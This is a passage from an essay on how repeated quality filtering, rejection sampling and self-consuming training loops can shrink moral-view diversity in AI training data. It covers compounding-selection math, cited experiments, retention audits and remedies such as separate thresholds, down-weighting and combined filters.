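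Some developers train the next filter on examples from human annotators instead of a filtered model. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one such filter, modelled on FineWeb-Edu's. Other developers use models to select data earlier, during crawling. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a crawler called Craw4LLM that uses a scoring model to decide which web addresses to visit. It achieved over 95% of the best attainable performance while visiting 21% of the addresses. A page it skips never enters the archive, so later filters cannot recover it and audits of the archive cannot find it.

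The effect over many generations depends on where the candidate texts come from. Most of the theory concerns generated text, where each model writes the candidates for the next model's training set. A view that one model has lost will then be missing from the next model's candidates. If every filter instead selects from the same stored web pages, the view remains among the candidates.

### How a small advantage compounds

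Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of item $x$ in a model's output after $t$ rounds, and let $w(x)$ be the weight that selection gives it. If the next model reproduces the selected data exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,w(y)}.$$

The denominator only makes the shares add up to one. Dividing the equation for view A by the equation for view B cancels it, which leaves

$$\frac{p_t(A)}{p_t(B)}=\left(\frac{w(A)}{w(B)}\right)^{t}\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}.$$

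Each round therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. If A starts with 60% of the answers and selection favours it by 1.1 to 1, its share rises to 62% after one round, about 80% after ten and 96% after thirty. Harsher selection eliminates B much faster. If a developer generates two answers each time and always keeps A if either answer is A, each round squares B's share, which falls from 40% to 16%, then 2.6%, then 0.07%.

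Thirty generations of large models would take decades at roughly the pace from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But a developer can repeat rejection sampling many times within one project, and Africa and Mani repeated it five times.

The equation assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a rare view can disappear by chance even if the filter has no bias. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2. If someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. The chance of getting no 2s in ten rolls of a fair die is $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16%.

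*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose performance on rare subjects early. Without any real data, their output eventually collapses to a single outcome. How often this would happen in practice is the field's most contested empirical question, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which cites several teams that treat collapse as a fixable engineering problem. The same survey also warns that a model that both writes and judges the answers rewards the mistakes it is most confident about.

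### Higher rewards, less variety

The central theorem about selection in such loops comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a model produces $K$ candidates, a curator picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The curator chooses candidate $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}},$$

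which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two answers to any number. When $K$ is very large, the selection weight is simply $e^{r(x)}$, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

This matches the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, in which a larger multiplier on the reward meant a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. Here the multiplier is the number of rounds, so $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $1/t$. In the earlier example, where annotators preferred A by only 60% to 40%, ten rounds would nearly eliminate B.

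For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb E_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the initial model's reach. As long as the answers' rewards differ, the variance is positive and the average goes up. The average can't rise past its maximum, so the variance must shrink to zero, and the model ends up giving only top-scoring answers.

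The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the initial model sometimes comes arbitrarily close to it, that the curators' reward function never changes, and that each new model copies its training data perfectly. A stronger theorem shows that the final distribution is the initial one with everything below the top score removed, but it requires the initial model to have some chance of hitting the maximum exactly.

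Repeated filtering necessarily removes only variation in reward. Answers that tie for the highest score keep their relative proportions, so two opposing moral views would both survive if the reward model gave them both exactly that score. Exact ties are unlikely because reward models give continuous scores.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model's output collapsed to aeroplanes. In a second test the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, yet the classes' shares grew more unequal over the rounds because the classifier is more confident about some classes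 than others. A quality filter is more like the second reward, since it isn't meant to favour any view. But a picture's class is far easier to recognise than a moral outlook, and the experiment doesn't show that a text filter's scores differ enough between outlooks to have this effect.

Reward models already select some generated training data. As the same paper notes, the image dataset LAION-Aesthetics includes generated pictures chosen by a reward model trained on human ratings. The documentation for those ratings warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

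### Fresh reference data

Developers can counter this narrowing with fresh reference data, which comes from outside the loop and which they mix back in at every round. If it makes up a share $f$ of the training data, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=f\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-f)\,\frac{p_t(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,w(y)}.$$

The table returns to the view that starts at 60% and has a 1.1-to-1 advantage. The fresh data always has the original 60/40 split.

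| Fresh data in each round | Where view A's share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 62% |

Fresh data stops the collapse but doesn't restore the original balance. No view's share can fall below $f$ times its share of the fresh data. In the harsh example where the developer always keeps A over B when choosing between two candidates, 20% fresh data would hold B at about 8.6%, just above the 8% minimum.

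Fresh data also helps preserve rare views. A view with a 1% share and a 1.1-to-1 disadvantage would fall to 0.06% after thirty rounds of selection alone. With 20% fresh data, it would settle at 0.73%.

Ferbach and colleagues proved two related results for mixtures of real and selected data. The average reward still rises above its starting level, so selection continues to have an effect. If there are $\lambda$ generated examples for every real one and $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, the distance from the reference distribution also stays limited:

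$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The condition means that generated data must make up less than $1/K$ of the total, which is under a quarter when curators choose from four candidates. The 68% example uses far more generated data than this and still settles. The theorem's limit is stricter because it has to cover much stronger preferences. In the test that used the classifier's confidence as the reward, a mixture with one third generated pictures kept the ten classes roughly equal.

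This protection works only if the data comes from outside. New web pages may contain the output of earlier models, and a developer who runs them through the old filter adds its bias to the supposedly fresh data.

Curators can also work against users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a loop in which a rival company pays some people to make misleading choices. If those choices run against ordinary users' preferences, the rewards may no longer converge to the maximum, and adding real data does not guarantee that the model will align with those users.

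### When a model supplies the labels

Fresh data plays a similar role when the model supplies labels instead of text. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a dataset that grows in every round by $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ examples labelled by the latest model. They measured bias as an average over the labels, such as the share of people in pictures that a model labels female. They proved that the bias of any later model differs from the bias of the human data by at most

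$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ limits how far one round of training can move a model's bias from that of its training data. If people supply a fifth of the new labels, the limit is $5\delta$. If they supply half, it is $2\delta$. Neither limit grows with the number of rounds.

The size of $\delta$ depends on what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose two thirds of the hospital workers in a set of pictures are nurses, but the pictures give no clue to anyone's job. A model that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses. If the model instead picks labels at random in the right proportions, it will call two thirds of them nurses, and the next dataset will keep the same balance. Rejection sampling that keeps only the top-scoring answer resembles the first model.

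The experiments mostly fit this account. In a version of CIFAR-10 where half the pictures showed dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied 80% of the new labels. The bias was much larger for pictures of activities such as cooking, in categories where 60 to 80% of the labels were female. The dataset average was 70%, but the first model labelled 90% of the pictures female, and the share rose to 97% after 16 rounds. When people supplied half the new labels, it still reached 95%. The bound allowed it to reach 100% in both cases, because the initial error was 20 points.

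Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text with the language model GPT-2. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, which they used as a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted limit. They had estimated $\delta$ from the first model only, but the theorem needs a value that holds for every possible mix of labels.

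Quality filters trained on an earlier model's labels resemble this setup, so a steady supply of human labels could limit how far successive filters drift. But the theorem assumes that the unlabelled examples always come from the same pool, and a filter that removes documents changes the pool.

### When preferences follow the model

In the results so far, human preferences are fixed or set from outside. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead models users whose preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them. Without reference data, this system can end in many different states. Any item can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' preferences.

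In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users selected 5,000 of 10,000 generated pictures in each of 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data in each round, the ten classes stayed close to equal whichever class the users initially preferred. With 50% reference data, aeroplanes settled at about half of the output.

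These runs provide little evidence about drifting preferences. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and the team attributes the change in the pictures to the share of generated data rather than to changing preferences.

The theorem about reference data also requires a much smaller share of generated data than the experiments used. It guarantees a single endpoint if $\eta(L_p+2L_w)<1$, where $\eta$ is the generated share and the two constants grow very quickly with the strength of users' preferences. At the strength used in the main experiment, the generated share would have to be below one part in ten billion. The team notes that the constants describe the worst case. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the stability at 10% generated data, which is an experimental finding.

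The paper's most practical result is about which reference data to collect. The team set a target share of at least 8% for each of four classes and assigned those classes higher collection costs, as if they were rare. It then calculated the cheapest mixture that should meet the target. The table shows each class's share after 20 rounds.

| Reference data | Generated share | Cost | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
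|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Calculated mixture | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

A developer could protect uncommon moral views in the same way, by collecting extra text that expresses them instead of more text of every kind. But the developer would have to list those views in advance, and a view that nobody thought of would get no protection.

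### Models that train on each other's output

For a single model, more selection brings the output closer to what the curators want. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) showed in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that this can reverse when two models share data. They trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one with a reward for warm colours and the other with a reward for cool ones. In each round, half the data was real and half was selected from generated pictures. They then added 2,000 selected pictures to the 8,000 that the warm-colour model received.

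The extra pictures raised that model's reward when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. At a higher level of mixing, they lowered it because the selected data reflected conflicting preferences. Adding them also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the amount of selection wasn't the only difference. By analogy, a developer who selects for respect for tradition could get less of it if much of the available text came from models selected for something else.

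Zhang and colleagues also proved that both models stabilize if each round contains enough real data. The gap between their final rewards and those of models trained only on real data then grows at most in proportion to the share of generated data.

Sharing data also makes models more alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks of models that train on one another's unfiltered output. They derived an upper limit on how different the models can remain, and showed that training on one another's output reduces the differences. Many competing developers may therefore preserve less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

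### Loops over a fixed archive

A developer who filters stored web pages can score the entire archive again in every round. The update is then

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_{\text{archive}}(x)\,w_t(x),$$

where $w_t$ is the weight given by the latest filter. The previous round's shares no longer appear directly, so a constant bias doesn't compound. View A, with its 60% share and 1.1-to-1 advantage, would have 62% after one round and still 62% after thirty.

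Bias can grow only if the filter's preferences follow its training data. Suppose that A's advantage equals its odds in the filter's training data raised to a power $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, A's share settles at 69%. If $a$ is 1 or more, A's share rises toward 100%. No study described here measures how closely a filter's preferences among moral views follow its training data. Schaffelder and Gatt found that a judge's preference for its own writing weakened after training on that writing, which suggests that filters don't always come to favour what they learn from.

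Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues ran such a loop on 11.49 million image-caption pairs from DataComp (*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, 2026). They trained a CLIP model on all the pairs and used it to select the top 30%. They then trained a new model from scratch on that 30% and used it to select again from the full set. The table gives average scores on 38 image tasks.

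| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | All pairs | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | Top 30% chosen by round 1's model | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | Top 30% chosen by round 2's model | 15.4 |
| Round 4 | Top 30% chosen by round 3's model | 15.6 |
| Comparison | Top 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 |
| Comparison | All pairs, four times as much training | 18.4 |

Repeated filtering helped, though less each time. Using the whole training budget on a single model without a filter helped much more. The team did not report which kinds of pictures each round gained or lost, so the scores don't show whether the selection became narrower.

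Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend training one model continuously and never discarding any data. After each round, their method mixes the top 30% back into the full dataset, which gives those pairs twice the weight of the others. A rejected pair is still drawn about 77% as often as before, however many rounds follow, and a later version of the model can move it into the top 30%. Keeping rejected pairs matters because a model can't easily tell a difficult example from a bad one. The team cites evidence that OpenAI's CLIP handles recent subjects such as Covid-19 poorly, so an old filter may reject material because it is new. It could reject a moral argument that became common only after the filter was trained for the same reason.

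### Filtering the same corpus repeatedly

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a loop in which rejected documents never return. A developer trains a model on a corpus $C_n$ and has it score each document for harm against a written set of rules, called a constitution. The developer then keeps only the documents below a threshold $\tau$:

$$C_{n+1}=\{d\in C_n : s_n(d)<\tau\}.$$

A new model trains on what is left, and the process repeats. Young proves that the process must stop at a corpus in which every document is accepted by the model trained on that corpus. The proof uses only the fact that the corpus is finite and never gains a document, so it guarantees nothing about what remains. An empty corpus meets the condition because it has no documents to reject. A corpus with only one side of a moral dispute also meets it if a model trained on that corpus accepts every document.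 The process also doesn't check whether the final model would have accepted documents that an earlier model rejected.

Young also argues that repeated filtering removes harmful text quickly. If every round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful text, a share of $(1-p)^n$ is left after $n$ rounds, even if the filters don't improve. But a model that repeated its predecessor's decisions would remove nothing, because every remaining document has already passed. The formula assumes that each model catches harmful text the last one missed, and a model that makes new decisions can also wrongly remove harmless text. If the filters wrongly removed 5% of one tradition's remaining harmless text each round and 15% of another's, about 60% of the first tradition's harmless text would be left after ten rounds, compared with 20% of the second's.

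A third result is meant to limit the loss of useful text. Let $S$ be the share of harmful documents removed and $K$ the share of useful documents kept. With $H$, $U$ and $B$ as the sets of harmful, useful and dual-use documents (those that are both harmful and useful), Young's bound for any corpus is

$$K\ge 1-S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}.$$

The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose there are 100 harmful and 1,000 useful documents, ten of which are both, and the filter removes only those ten. Then $S$ is 0.1, and under the bound at least 99.9% of the useful documents should remain, but only 99% do. The proof describes a worst case but assumes that the removed documents include dual-use ones only in proportion to their share of all harmful documents. It also ignores harmless documents removed by mistake, which are the main concern for moral diversity. Without such mistakes, the filter could remove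 at most $|B|/|U|$ of the useful documents, or 1% here.

Young also suggests a gentler version that changes documents' weights instead of deleting them. A model compares pairs of documents, and each document's weight is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins, which is the compounding update again. If one document wins 55% of its comparisons and another wins 45%, the ratio of their weights would grow by a factor of 1.22 per round, or about 7.4 after ten rounds if the win rates stayed the same. Documents would keep some weight, but after many rounds it could be too small to matter.

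The paper is a proposal without experiments, and Young acknowledges its limits. A vague or badly chosen constitution would produce an equally flawed corpus. The process guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values, and later rounds might achieve little. Documents that are harmless separately could still be dangerous in combination.

Young also acknowledges that a model may need to see harmful text to recognise it, in which case the filters would get worse. Longpre and colleagues' results on toxicity support this worry. Young replies that a model trained on clean text would detect harmful text because it would be unfamiliar. But writing from a small religious or philosophical tradition might also be unfamiliar. A filter that relied on unfamiliarity would then be most likely to reject the views that earlier rounds of filtering had already made rare.

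### Corpora that people can read

The best argument for Young's proposal is that people can read a corpus but not a model's weights. If reviewers read 3,000 documents drawn at random from the final corpus and found none unacceptable, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand documents in the corpus was unacceptable.

Such a sample is good evidence about what the corpus contains, but it can't include documents expressing a moral view that is missing from the corpus. The loop's records are more useful for finding missing views, because every round produces a score for each remaining document and a set of rejected documents that people can also read. In Young's example, the first model gives a document a harm score of 0.4 and keeps it, and the second gives it 0.6 and removes it. Both rounds use the same constitution, so the change must come from how the second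 model applies it. If many of the documents whose scores changed in this way came from one moral tradition, the developer could notice the drift and restore them before training the next model.

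## How exclusions can be detected and reduced

Reading a sample of the filtered corpus can't show whether filtering made a moral view rarer. If reviewers find a view in one of every 20,000 documents, it might have been twice as common before filtering, or it might have been just as rare. Finding no examples also proves little, because a random sample of 10,000 documents would miss a view that rare 61% of the time. An auditor needs to know what share of the documents expressing the view the filter kept, which requires access to the rejected documents.

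### The audit step by step

1. Draw a random sample of documents before any filtering. Store each one with its scores and the step that rejected it, if any.
2. Label the sample for moral viewpoint, hiding the scores from the people or models who do the labelling.
3. Compare the viewpoints' retention rates at the threshold the developer uses.
4. Repeat the comparison among documents of equal writing quality, as judged by someone other than the filter.
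5. Run a second filter, built to a different standard, on the same documents.

The sample has to be drawn before the rule-based steps because they also remove good text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset, reports that a conventional set of rules and a perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly.

Step 4 matters because a gap in retention can arise without any bias against a view. Suppose a filter keeps 14% of well-edited pages and 2% of rough ones, whatever they argue. If two thirds of the pages defending view A are well edited, the filter keeps 10% of them. If only a quarter of the pages defending view B are well edited, it keeps 5%. The gap disappears when the auditor compares pages of equal quality, but a smaller share of view B's pages still reaches the model. Both comparisons are worth reporting,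 because the overall one measures what the model loses and the one at equal quality tests whether the filter treats the view itself differently.

A second filter helps only if its standard differs from the first one's. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compared a French filter with filters for groups of Nordic and Romance languages, all trained with the same kinds of good examples. The two group filters' rankings of French documents had correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 with the French filter's, so they would probably miss most of the documents it misses. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's make a better pair. Su and colleagues found that only 10% of the documents that at least one classifier rated highly got a high rating from both.

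### Sample size and cost

To distinguish retention rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at 5% significance with 80% power, an auditor needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

documents for each viewpoint. For rates of 10% and 5%, $n$ is about 430. If a viewpoint appears in one document in 10,000, finding 430 examples means screening about 4.3 million documents.

Storing the documents would take only about 16 gigabytes if they were the average size of those in *Olmo 3*'s deduplicated web pool. Scoring is cheap. Olmo 3's developers spent about $11,300 on computing to clean their 252.6 billion raw pages, and quality classifiers accounted for only a quarter of the processing time.

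Labelling takes the most time. At one minute per document, people would need about 72,000 hours, or 40 working years. A language model could screen the documents first, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of those that don't contain the view, people would still spend about 720 hours checking 43,000 false positives.

Skipping that check weakens the test. In the audit of African American Language, annotators confirmed only about 42% of the flagged texts. If 40% of flagged documents express a view, and the filter keeps 5% of those and 10% of the rest, the measured retention rate is 8%. Distinguishing 8% from 10% takes about 3,200 documents, seven times as many as distinguishing 5% from 10%. Testing many views also requires more documents. To distinguish 5% from 10% for 20 views while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, an auditor needs about 820 documents per view.

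It takes less work to run the filter on texts whose outlook is already known, such as 430 sermons or essays from each tradition. Reflection AI ran this kind of check on its curated technical collections and found that standard filters would have removed 1.8 trillion tokens from them, or 13% of the distinct text in its pretraining mixture. However, published sermons are probably better edited than forum posts defending the same beliefs, so results for the sermons may not apply to the posts.

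### Separate thresholds for groups or topics

If an audit finds a gap in retention rates, the most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering group B's threshold by half a standard deviation makes the two rates equal. The added pages are as good as group A's if the gap came from bias, but worse if it reflected real differences in quality.

The clearest test comes from image classification. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found that one pruning method removed entire classes when it kept 10% of a 100-class dataset, although it had arguably the best average accuracy. Their alternative trains a preliminary model, measures its errors on each class, sets larger quotas for the classes with more errors, and fills each quota with randomly chosen pictures from that class. This improved accuracy on the worst class but lowered average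 accuracy somewhat.

Two equally common classes, one of which varies twice as much as the other, illustrate the trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy. The best classifier for average accuracy misclassifies 4.8% of the less varied class and 12.1% of the more varied one. If the developer halves the dataset by keeping a third of the less varied class and two thirds of the more varied one, both error rates become 9.1%. The higher error rate falls by three points, while the average rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

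Evidence from language models is less direct. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that the DCLM classifier probably selects too little code. Adding code chosen by a separate method that favours variety gave the best overall results. In *Olmo 3*, small models did better when the developers both set each topic's share and favoured high-quality text than when they did only one. But the developers defined the quality tiers relative to each topic throughout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate thresholds.

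Setting thresholds also takes work. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes training 207 models on 29 billion tokens each to find suitable thresholds for different languages. Those thresholds were for fixed rules, not learned filters.

Separate thresholds also depend on accurate labels. In a test, the topic classifier in *Olmo 3* recognised 79% of religious pages and 65% of pages about social life. The pages it missed would be compared with pages on other subjects. Moral outlook is probably harder to label than topic.

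Someone also has to choose the groups and their shares. The Olmo developers trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the topic shares they predicted would give the best benchmark results. The resulting mixture strongly favoured science and software, so the benchmarks helped determine how much religious and political text went into training.

### Lower weights instead of removal

A developer can also keep rejected pages but sample them less often. For example, suppose a filter accepts 10% of all pages but only 5% of those expressing a certain view. Accepted pages have a sampling weight of 1.

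| Weight of rejected pages | Their share of the training text | The view's share, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 76% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% |

A very small weight keeps the view from disappearing but barely increases its share. A weight of 0.1 restores about half of the lost share, but pages the filter rejected then make up almost half the training text. If 2% of those pages were harmful, almost 1% of the training data would be harmful.

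Several experiments suggest that less strict selection can improve ordinary performance. *OPUS* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly selects data during pretraining. Always taking the top-scoring candidates gave an average benchmark score of 40.49, while drawing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, gave 41.75. This is probably because the top candidates overlap, so taking only those reduces variety. *Olmo 3* reports that repeating the best text while keeping some weaker text worked better than keeping only the top 5, 10, 30 or 50%.

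Larger models seem to benefit from looser filters. When Reflection AI sampled uniformly from the top tiers of data ranked into 20 quality tiers, the best number of tiers to include rose from three in its smallest tests to six in its largest. Reflection AI used nine for its final model because that model was much larger still.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* estimates that training on all 240 trillion tokens of one web archive would beat training on a standard filtered version only if the training run used about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times its estimate of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs, so removing every filter is not yet practical.

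The same experiments suggest that poor text does less damage than developers might expect. A 330-million-parameter model eventually made better predictions when the experimenters added up to twice as many tokens of web pages with shuffled words. False statements written like reliable text could still teach a model errors. The paper also cites an argument by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later, but none of this work measured moral views.

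### Combining filters

The effect of combining filters depends on whether a page must pass all of them or only one. Suppose two filters each accept 10% of pages and their decisions are unrelated, but the first accepts only 5% of pages expressing a certain view. If a page must pass both, the filters keep pages expressing that view at half the average rate, the same as the first filter alone. If passing either one is enough, they keep them at about 76% of the average rate (14.5% against 19%). If passing either one is enough but both filters accept only 5% of these pages, the rate is 51% of the average, so the second filter hardly helps.

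Su and colleagues tested the more permissive approach by ranking documents with three classifiers and giving each document the highest of its three ratings. This increased the high-quality share of the text from 9–14% to 25%. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on the selection of a single classifier. *GneissWeb* also reports a slightly higher score for its own combination of filters (51.7) than for four alternatives (51.1 to 51.3), including one that required pages to pass both of its fastText classifiers.

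Accepting pages that pass any one filter would be a mistake for harm filters. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful pages independently, a harmful page has a 19% chance of getting through if it needs to pass only one, compared with 1% if it must pass both. A developer could accept pages that pass at least one quality filter and still require them to pass every harm filter, although harm filters have biases of their own.

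Combining filters doesn't require anyone to list moral views in advance, which is an advantage over group thresholds. But the people who build the filters still decide what counts as quality, and combining filters does little to retain a view that every filter scores poorly.

Su and colleagues also tried to make low-quality pages usable by having a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. The average benchmark score rose from 52.5 to 54.0. They did not check whether the new versions were faithful to the originals, and they warn that rewriting may reduce variety.

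### Reward models for several populations

These remedies apply mainly to documents. For chatbot answers, a developer could replace the single reward with judgements from several groups. No published experiment appears to have selected training data this way and then measured the range of moral views the trained model expresses.

The closest recent work is *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which aims to stop chatbots from too readily endorsing the actions of users who ask for personal advice. For each prompt, a language model lists other people the situation affects and picks the three most relevant. The model being trained then writes ten answers, some from those people's perspectives. The first model predicts whether the user and each of the three people would veto each answer. Training favours answers with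 no predicted vetoes over answers with at least one.

On general advice questions, the average gap between the models' and human advisers' endorsement rates fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. For users who stated an intention to cause harm, the endorsement rate fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. In disputes where the top-rated Reddit reply blamed the user, the share of answers that cleared the user fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. But the trained model also blamed more users whom Reddit had cleared.

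The method takes a lot of compute because every prompt requires 40 imagined verdicts in each round of training. Reusing data can save some of this, since data built for an 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter model.

A veto can produce widely acceptable advice while reducing the variety of moral positions. In the earlier example of two opposing camps and a compromise, the standard reward model gave the majority's answer the highest score. If each camp vetoed the answer it rated zero, only the compromise would remain. The imagined people in this method also react only to whether an answer endorses or criticises the user, so they would treat religious and secular reasons for the same advice alike.

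The language model selects whose views count and guesses what those views would be. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that its guesses may reflect stereotypes or cultural bias, and that Reddit users don't represent all cultures. They also state that the method isn't meant to represent whole populations. A developer who wanted that would have to recruit people from each population and decide how much weight to give each and how to handle disagreements.

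### Deliberate exclusion

A filter need not retain every view at the same rate. A developer may have good reason to leave out recruitment material for a violent movement, even if it is well written and sincerely argued. A low retention rate would then show that the filter works as intended. Restoring such text for the sake of variety could expose users to harm.

Other exclusions protect people's privacy. For one part of its corpus, *Olmo 3* used language models to find personal information in academic PDFs. The developers considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, so a research article that named its author's employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details could not. This step removed 4.9% of the remaining documents.

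Some authors would also rather be left out. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is in web corpora never consented to its use or even knew about it. The crawler that collected the PDFs for *Olmo 3* identified itself, followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. Reflection AI removed code with restrictive licences. A small religious community might not want a company to train a chatbot on its teachings, and a developer who collected more of its writing to correct an imbalance would then be overriding that preference.

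Privacy and safety concerns also limit audits of rejected documents, which may contain bank statements or dangerous instructions. A developer could delete the most sensitive text after labelling it and keep only its scores and labels, or let outside auditors read it under restricted access.

Developers can't train on everything, so they have to select, and the reasonable complaint is about choices they don't disclose. Many recent technical reports barely describe their filters. A developer could publish its criteria and the retention rate for each viewpoint it tested, and state which exclusions were deliberate. Critics could then dispute a particular choice or point out a viewpoint the developer hadn't tested. Publishing the classifier itself would let others repeat the tests, but it would also help people with an agenda write pages that pass the filter.
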